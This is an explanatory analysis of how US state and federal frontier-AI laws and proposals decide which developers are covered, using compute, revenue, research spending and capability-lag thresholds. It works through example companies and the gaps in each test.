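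By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Two Silicon Valley industry groups opposed the bill outright, while Anthropic supported it. The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

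The September version was stricter for some developers. In July, the revenue test was part of the only definition of a covered developer, so a company below $100 million would have had no duties. The September version added the lower tier, which gave some basic duties to a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue. One with $300 million lost most of the duties it would have had under the July version.

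The legislature also changed who could adjust the definitions. Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have defined "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and updated the definition every year. The Attorney General would also have had to alert the legislature if developers that had less money or were less advanced might create substantial catastrophic risk. Adding those developers to the definition would have required a new law.

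The final version replaced the Attorney General's power to change the threshold by regulation with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that these recommendations have no effect until the legislature adopts them.

The department must consider whether developers could work out their status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. It should also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The instructions to the department describe large frontier developers as "well-resourced", which suggests legislators chose revenue as a stand-in for resources.

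The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments on the three definitions by June 1, 2026. On August 7, the State of California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no recommendations as filed.

### New York and Illinois

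The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally used compute to decide which developers were large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced the compute test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

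Illinois' SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two thresholds but defines a frontier developer slightly differently. California and New York include anyone who "intends to use" enough computing power, and Illinois leaves those words out. A developer partway through a run that would pass 10^26 could try to argue that it is not yet a frontier developer in Illinois. The difference may never matter, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical".

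The main differences lie elsewhere:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at New York institutions | None |
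| Government bodies | Not mentioned in the definitions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. If a New York university sold access to a frontier model, the exemption would probably not cover those sales. A university in another state gets no exemption for a model it operates in New York. The law also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium.

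The revenue test may not exempt universities in the other two states, because many large private ones take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. The compute threshold probably exempts more of them, since few could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. Public universities may fall outside the Illinois law altogether, because it defines a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation.

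Illinois' main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

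This audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass with a weak framework if it covered the required topics and the developer followed it. Latham & Watkins also expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

### Which companies are covered

California does not require developers to register, so its law produces no official list of covered companies. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks, but publishing one doesn't prove that a company is a large frontier developer. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily.

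New York and Illinois will provide better evidence, because from January 1, 2027, each state must publish a list of the companies that have filed a disclosure statement. From that date, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement must name the developer's main owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This should help officials work out whose revenue to add together.

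Until those lists appear, outsiders have to estimate which companies are covered. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, for example, describes the Illinois law as likely to affect companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The law firm based this judgement on the thresholds, not on filings from the three companies.

The lists could also be incomplete, since the specific penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue that puts a company in the upper tier. Both states apply it to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing. Neither law defines that term, which presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

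### How growth outruns the revenue test

AI companies often describe their size by their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $75 million of services in December has a run rate of $900 million. The state laws instead use a company's revenue for the preceding calendar year, which can be much lower than its run rate if the company is growing.

Suppose a lab that has already trained a frontier model makes its first sales on January 1, 2027, and its run rate climbs evenly from zero to $900 million by the end of December. Its revenue for the year is the average run rate, $450 million. Because this is below $500 million, the lab stays in the lower tier for all of 2028.

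If its run rate keeps climbing at the same pace, the lab will earn $1.35 billion in revenue in 2028 and end the year with a run rate of $1.8 billion. It will become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, a little over 17 months after its run rate crossed $500 million in July 2027. Illinois would give it another 90 days to hire an auditor.

When growth is even and starts from zero, the revenue booked is half the run rate at the end of the year. A lab could therefore finish its first year with a run rate of up to $1 billion and remain in the lower tier. The gap is wider if the run rate grows by a constant percentage, because more of the year's sales then come near the end. If the run rate starts the year at *a* and ends it at *b*, the revenue booked is:

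revenue = (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A lab whose run rate grows this way from $90 million to $900 million books $810 million ÷ 2.3, or about $352 million, in revenue. At the same growth rate, a lab could end the year with a run rate of nearly $1.28 billion and still have booked just under $500 million. If it grew tenfold again the next year, its run rate would be almost $12.8 billion by the time it entered the upper tier. Very few companies grow that fast for two years, but a lab that did would be one legislators particularly wanted to cover.

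Because of the same lag, a developer whose revenue falls below $500 million stays in the upper tier until the following January.

The lag has the advantage that a developer keeps the same status all year and can plan around it. A test based on run rate would respond faster, but one unusually good month could push a company over the threshold, and companies calculate run rates differently. Using the last four quarters instead of the last calendar year would shorten the delay without these problems. Under the current laws, Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching the thresholds to monitor their growth and prepare well in advance.

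### The test companies

Nvidia, with revenue of $96 billion a quarter, and Meta, with its advertising revenue, are both far above the $500 million threshold, so whether either is a large frontier developer depends only on compute. The models in the previous section's table, Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, were both below 10^26. If either company has since trained a model above that level, it became a large frontier developer, even if the model earned nothing.

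xAI passed the compute test with Grok-3, and since SpaceX owns it, SpaceX's revenue counts as well. OpenAI is the sort of company these laws were written for, although it has not published the compute figures that would confirm its status. Mistral hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge whether it meets even the compute condition.

DeepSeek's V3 was far below the compute threshold. If a later model crossed it, DeepSeek would be a frontier developer, and officials would need to know its revenue and that of any company under the same control. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, and an American state would have trouble forcing a Chinese company to produce them. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them in New York, DeepSeek might meet this condition without doing any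 business there.

The New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't cover the Technology Innovation Institute, whatever it trained, because their definitions of a "person" exclude government bodies. California's definitions don't address whether government bodies are covered.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case because it has no product to sell but could afford a very large training run. It has raised about $8 billion from investors, which is not revenue. In the previous section's example, 20,000 H100 chips running for 100 days could, at best, just pass 10^26 operations. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, that run would cost $144 million, less than 2% of what the company has raised.

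After such a run, Safe Superintelligence would be a frontier developer in the lower tier. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a framework, and it would not have to publish a transparency report unless it released the model. It would also not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, because only large developers have that duty. A well-funded lab that used its model only inside the company would therefore be exempt from the rule that deals most directly with such use.

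### Ability to pay and ability to cause harm

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can bear the cost of regulation. Much of the work of writing a framework and preparing for an audit is probably similar for large and small companies. If that work cost $1 million a year, it would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in sales, but at most 0.2% for a company in the upper tier. New York and Illinois also make large developers pay for administering the laws, a charge that would be hard to justify for companies with few customers.

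Revenue is a poorer measure for labs funded by investment, such as Safe Superintelligence. A test based on spending would give a different result for them. The penalties also don't scale with a company's ability to pay. The maximum is the same for a company with $501 million in revenue as for Nvidia, which takes in $1 million in under a minute and a half.

Revenue is also easier to check than compute. Companies already calculate it for their tax returns, and auditors examine the accounts of every company listed on an American stock exchange. Training compute gets no comparable independent check. But private companies usually don't publish their accounts, so regulators can verify their revenue more easily than journalists or forecasters can.

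None of the three laws defines "gross revenues", which leaves some room for argument. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through a cloud company, which keeps $120 million. Depending on how the lab accounts for those sales, its revenue is either $600 million or $480 million, and only the first figure puts it in the upper tier.

The revenue test has the further advantage of limiting how fast the upper tier grows. As computing power gets cheaper, more small developers will be able to train models above 10^26 operations, but the full set of duties will apply to them only if their revenue also exceeds the threshold.

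The main problem with the revenue test is that a model doesn't become safer when its developer earns less from it. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on sales. A company that releases a model's weights for free may reach more people than one that charges for access, while earning much less. It also gives up most of its control over how people use the model.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law. Until one passes, a small frontier developer in California has to report incidents but doesn't have to publish a plan for preventing them.

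The original version of New York's law used compute to decide which developers were large, so a lab with no revenue could have been in the upper tier. The amendment that brought the law into line with California's removed that possibility.

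## Research spending, and whether to define scope by company or by model

A lab that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything is small if measured by revenue. In July 2025, while California's legislators were still deciding how to define a large developer, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using spending instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, rather than to models of a certain size.

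Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large, varied datasets and give those models broad abilities that match or exceed ordinary human thinking. The wording is only illustrative, and they would consider a different dollar figure, a test that counts only spending on computing power, or a combination of the two.

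They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems. This is not a count of firms above $1 billion, though they clearly expect the two groups to be similar.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many dangers come from how a developer runs its whole business. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build its own models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to catch one. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that has a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. A rule that applied to each model separately might not cover the danger of combining them.

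Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drugmakers. American regulators assess drugs individually because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug riskier once it is on the market. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, and many of the rules for banks depend on the bank's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its developer has to keep monitoring it for new kinds of attack.

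This supports giving a developer duties that cover its whole business, but it doesn't settle which developers should have them. A law could regulate everything done by any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 is fairly close to it, with a two-part test of compute and revenue.

Their case for a company test therefore depends more on the weaknesses of model tests. Besides small reasoning models such as o1-mini, they point to questions that lawmakers would have to settle in any definition of training compute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing power that customers use might count as training. A model above the threshold might also help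 design a far more efficient successor whose own training falls below the threshold.

Each question has several reasonable answers. If states chose different answers, the same model could fall under the law in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to investigate whether they had done so.

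A law could instead apply directly to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about how to measure those abilities, and that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Supporters of a research spending threshold argue that it is a more stable criterion than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change less often than the models do. Legislators without technical training can also follow changes in which companies lead. A high enough threshold exempts start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few firms.

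The dollar figure may become outdated sooner than the list of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested $1 billion a year for the whole frontier. A year later, a bill in Congress set its top tier at $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year.

A developer could try to evade a spending test by dividing its research among several companies that each stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes look past the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any such attempt to be obvious, because so few firms are near the frontier.

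### The California Report's objection

Three weeks earlier, the experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had taken a more sceptical view of company tests. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concludes that "generic developer-level thresholds" are generally undesirable.

One reason is that such thresholds can miss important developers. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. They add that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as number of employees. The other reason is that these thresholds can catch very large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because a figure for the whole business doesn't separate its AI work from the rest.

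Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four families:

- Developer-level thresholds use properties of the organisation, such as its number of employees.
- Cost-level thresholds use the resources that went into a model, such as training compute or money.
- Model-level thresholds use properties of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- Impact-level thresholds use the model's effects, such as its number of commercial users.

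One recommendation to lawmakers is to start with the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect start-ups can reasonably exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should define its scope by tests of that ability, and one aimed at large-scale disruption should define it by how widely people use the model.

Lawmakers then have to consider when a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the last problem with earlier AI rules in New York, which left companies to decide whether they were covered. Many companies published nothing, and it is hard to tell whether a silent company is exempt or breaking the rule.

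They also advise against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. Like Kumar and Manning, they think it may work best as a first filter. They still consider it perhaps the most attractive of the cost-level measures, because money and dataset size are hard to compare across developers.

### How far a spending test answers the objection

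Ball and Ramakrishnan's test falls between two of these families because it measures cost across all of a developer's AI work rather than for one model. Since it counts only AI work, it also differs from the "customary" business measures that Bommasani and colleagues warn against.

A threshold based on AI research spending deals fairly well with large companies that are only exploring AI. Suppose a bank has $50 billion in revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI, mostly to detect fraud and answer customers' questions. Its revenue is far above any threshold in the state laws, but its AI spending is below $1 billion. Most of the $300 million wouldn't count anyway, because the sample statute covers only work on broadly capable models.

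A spending test also covers labs with few employees and little revenue but a great deal of money, such as Safe Superintelligence.

A threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending doesn't cover a developer that builds a capable model cheaply. At the figures used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips ($3 an hour per chip, running at 20% to 60% of peak speed), the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3 would cost roughly $5 million to $14 million. That leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs, but those would have to cost about 70 times the higher figure to bring the total to $1 billion in one year.

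The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Even if efficiency improves at the slowest rate Epoch AI cites and chip prices stay constant, a model that cost $1 billion in computation to train would cost about $95 million four years later. A developer could then be far below the threshold with a model as capable as one that had earlier put a company above it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan call this objection perhaps the more concerning of the two they consider. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they think a company test would still be necessary but might not be adequate. A second company test might work for a while if only a manageable number of firms had such models. If too many firms had them, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They consider strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models, which they fear would threaten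 personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they emphasise different purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want governments to learn about new risks early. A spending test suits that purpose because new risks are likely to appear first at the companies spending the most. It is much less suitable for preventing the misuse of abilities that many developers already know how to build, and the DeepSeek example is most persuasive on this point.

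### Counting and checking the money

A spending test needs a definition of AI research, and small differences in wording can change the amount counted by hundreds of millions of dollars. The sample statute counts work on broadly capable models, so it would probably exclude a company's spending on software for ranking advertisements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill to use a spending test, defines "AI-related development expenditures" more broadly. They include money paid or owed for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence, whether or not it is general-purpose. The definition doesn't list the expense of running a finished model for customers.

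Rented computing power would count under either definition if the developer used it for research. For chips that a developer owns, the result depends on when the cost is counted. Suppose a lab buys $1.2 billion of chips in 2027, uses them for four years, and spends little on anything else. If the whole price counts when the lab pays it, the lab is above $1 billion in 2027 and remains covered in 2028 because of the previous year's spending. If the cost is spread evenly over the four years, the lab's counted spending is only about $300 million a year and the test never covers it.

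The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem. It counts money paid or owed regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts, and it adds up 36 months of spending instead of one calendar year. But it counts only spending "attributable" to development, and that share would come from the lab's own records. If the lab uses 40% of its chips' time for research and the rest to serve customers, $480 million of the purchase would count, and the lab would again be below $1 billion.

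Prices also differ between developers, which is one reason their spending is hard to compare. At the $3 rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between about $140 million and $420 million. The same run would probably cost Nvidia less, because it doesn't pay a markup on its own chips. A law can reduce this difference by pricing every developer's computing power at the same market rate, as another bill in Congress does.

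Regulators could demand a private company's accounts, invoices and payroll, but they would still have to decide which employees and chips were doing AI research. An auditor who approved the company's total spending may not have checked how much of it went to AI research. A test based on planned spending is even harder to check, because a company can revise its budget, but it can cover companies before they spend the money.

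Forecasters usually have to work from press reports, but they can often rule a company out. A start-up that has raised, borrowed and earned $300 million in total can't have spent $1 billion. Showing that a company has crossed the threshold is much harder, because a lab that has raised $8 billion may still have most of it in the bank.

### The federal proposals of 2026

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 uses spending alone. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that obligations should apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could cover a well-funded lab with no sales. Only revenue from AI counts, so Meta's advertising would probably count for much less than under the state laws. It is unclear whether Nvidia's sales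 of chips for AI would count as AI revenue. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria every year and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

OpenAI released its own plan, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, the same month. In it, OpenAI asks Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied those laws' definitions, the $500 million revenue test would become national. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan would also replace the states' laws with federal law.

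In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework that applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The framework notes that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has published a federal blueprint, but it doesn't describe whom Google's would cover.

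At $3 an hour, even an efficient run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so that spending test would add little to the compute test. It would delay coverage slightly, because a new developer would not have spent $100 million until about day 70 of a 100-day run. It would also no longer cover a developer that had trained one large model and then stopped. If the price of computing power fell by about 30%, the spending test would begin to exempt some developers that the compute test covers. ARI wants regulators to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

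Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of their draft Great American AI Act, which stayed close to the state laws' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but uses spending as well as revenue to define its two upper tiers. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. A very large one must also have a licensed outside organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

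Developers check their status at the start of each month, using their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A fast-growing lab could therefore move up a tier within weeks of crossing the threshold, instead of waiting until the next calendar year as it would under the state laws. Affiliates' figures also count, but the bill as introduced mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could exclude a parent that owns a lab directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

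An official in the Department of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. That makes sense if the main worry is that growth and inflation will bring in too many companies. But if dangerous models become cheaper to build, covering developers below the thresholds would require a new law.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. The system must have cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

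Pricing the run at cloud rates treats developers that own chips the same as those that rent them. At $3 an hour, $100 million buys between about 2.4 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the European and American compute thresholds. That amount rises as computing power gets cheaper, so unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, the test would not automatically cover more and more models. Read strictly, the revenue condition would exempt a newly released system, because it can't have earned anything the year before.

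| Proposal | Training compute | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No test | No test | Over $1 billion on AI research, last year or planned this year |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year from AI, or the spending test | Over $1 billion a year on AI research, or the revenue test |
| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP | No test | At least $100 million on training in the past year |
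| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No direct test | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year | Over $100 million to train the system |

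A lab that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would meet the tests in the first three proposals. It would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier however much it spent, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply to it. A lab with a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model, $600 million a year in AI sales and $400 million a year in research spending would meet only Anthropic's test, unless the model had cost over $100 million to train and had itself earned $500 million.

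Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what the model can do, not by any of these measures, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that no comprehensive federal law was in force at the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and the FRONTIER Act was under revision. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of changes that would let stronger state laws remain in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared.

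Obernolte hoped to pass a federal AI bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. It is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

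### The test companies

Published figures give very little information about how much the eight companies spend on AI. Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and report their research and development spending, but the totals also cover products such as Meta's headsets and Nvidia's chips. For Nvidia, it is debatable whether designing a chip for AI training counts as AI development. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish comparable accounts.

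xAI is easier to place by spending than by revenue. SpaceX's income from rocket launches can put xAI in the upper tier of a state law, but the cost of building a rocket isn't AI research. SpaceX's own AI spending would still count wherever the rule includes affiliates.

Safe Superintelligence has enough money to spend more than $1 billion in a year, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has done so. If its 50 or so staff cost $2 million each, they would account for $100 million. The other $900 million would be enough to rent about 34,000 chips for a year at $3 per chip per hour.

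The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition might exempt the company even then. The bill's definitions don't explain "gross revenues", so the exemption could depend on whether interest on investors' money counts. At 4% a year, about $420 million in the bank would earn $50 million over 36 months.

Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute may both spend well under $1 billion on research. At the same chip prices, training Falcon 180B would have cost between about $5 million and $16 million, and training a Mistral model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have cost between $14 million and $42 million. The cost of training DeepSeek's V3 is in the same range. A threshold low enough to include DeepSeek based on that training run alone would also include many ordinary start-ups, some of which spend that much on far less capable models.

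## How close a developer's models are to the best available

Training compute, revenue and research spending are indirect measures of how good a developer's models are. A rule can also test model quality directly, which is harder to do but can give a very different result. DeepSeek's V3, for example, fell well short of the compute and spending thresholds, but by the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, it was only about three and a half months behind the best model in the world when it came out in December 2024.

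### Three meanings of "frontier"

Pledges and research papers usually describe the best models as "frontier" models, but they use the word in three different senses.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a group of companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, cover general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A strict reading includes only the best model and any that tie with it. The plural "models" suggests a larger group, but the commitments don't define its size.

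*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. The word "could" matters because such abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know that its model has them.

The most recent definition, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

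Suppose a model released in January 2027 leads all others and can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It is a frontier model under all three definitions. By January 2029, if rivals have kept improving, it will neither match the best models nor be within a year of them, but Anderljung and colleagues' definition will still cover it because it can still help with the weapon. The other two definitions drop developers that fall behind, while under Anderljung and colleagues' definition the number of frontier developers can keep growing as more companies learn to build such models, much as it does under a fixed compute threshold.

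### How a time-lag rule works

Under a one-year rule, a regulator counts a model as a frontier model if it scores at least as well on a broad set of benchmarks as the best model available a year before the assessment date. The threshold rises one year after the release of each new best model.

Brundage and colleagues wanted a definition for audits, in which independent experts check a developer's safety claims using confidential information. They based it on capability rather than compute or research spending because capability is more directly related to the risks.

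The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, which covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. Models that a company keeps to itself are therefore left out of the comparison. Brundage and colleagues refer only to the state of the art, without saying whether it includes such models. They also include systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, such as tools for running code.

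Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rules based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and explain than theirs, and that companies can more easily predict whether they will apply. They think this helps explain why regulators use those measures more often. Their rule can also miss dangerous specialised models, so they suggest that a law could add separate thresholds for particular risks and cover any model that meets at least one.

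How many models the rule covers also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems would be in scope if general capability scores rose more slowly, and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. On Epoch's capability index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-year rule covers models up to roughly 14 points behind the leader. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for earlier models, it would cover only those within about 6 points. But the number of covered models might not stay low, because developers who were behind would have time to catch up. If the best score did not rise for two years, the rule would cover every developer that had reached it by then, which could be many.

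A long lag imposes audits on some developers whose models pose little risk, and a small start-up might drop a product because it can't handle even a basic audit. Covering many developers can also increase demand for audits so quickly that auditors do careless work. But a short lag leaves some risky developers unaudited. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly, and they want any legal threshold to be easy to change.

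The paper recommends a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general, which includes developers within a year of the leader. For the companies whose models are closest to the best, it recommends a deeper audit that relies less on the company's own statements. Most of its proposals concern models whose weights are not public, so DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, could meet the paper's definition of a frontier developer and still fall outside much of what it recommends.

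### The rule on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) set at 150.

The method gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and fits a curve that relates a model's index score *C* to its expected result on that benchmark:

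expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose score equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should get about 88%, a model at 170 about 99.8%, and a model at 180 almost 100%, so the benchmark can distinguish between models near 140 but is almost useless for comparing the two strongest. Epoch AI explains that the index can compare models from different years even after individual benchmarks become too easy, because it links easy and hard tests through models tested on both.

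In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 167. The best score a year earlier was GPT-5's 150, so a one-year rule would have covered every model at 150 or above. A six-month rule would have required 156.22, GPT-5.3 Codex's score, and a three-month rule 161.71, GPT-5.5 Pro's score. The table applies these thresholds to the test companies, using Epoch's September 1 scores for every model except Astra, which came out two days later.

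| Company | Best-scoring model | Score | 90% interval | Within one year | Within six months | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 154.5 to 158.3 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 155.18 | 153.5 to 157.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 153.4 to 157.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.11 | 141.1 to 144.8 | No | No | No |
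| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 142.51 | 139.7 to 145.3 | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 180B | 111.73 | 103.6 to 118.6 | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | none released | unknown | – | ? | ? | ? |

Nvidia passes the revenue test and the European compute test, but its best model was about 17 months behind the leader. Mistral's best model was more than 20 months behind. No developer based in the European Union reached 150 in Epoch's table, so a worldwide capability test would have left the EU with no major labs. Such a test is reasonable for forecasting who will build the most powerful AI, but it would be a poor way to choose companies for a survey of Europe's AI industry.

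The index also reverses the compute test's ranking of Falcon 180B above DeepSeek-V3, putting V3 21 points ahead.

xAI fails the six-month test by 0.07 points, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in its score. For most recent models, the 90% interval extends about two points either side of the central estimate. At 14 points a year, two points is about seven weeks of progress. A three-month lag is only about 3.5 points wide, so measurement error can easily decide a company's status. A one-year lag is much wider than the error, though companies near its edge have the same problem.

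The number of major labs also depends heavily on how long a lag is allowed. With Astra's score used for OpenAI, ten of the developers in Epoch's table were within a year of the leader on September 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Thinking Machines and four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Five were within six months, and only OpenAI and Anthropic were within three. A three-month limit would therefore have excluded Google DeepMind, so it is probably too strict to define a "major lab".

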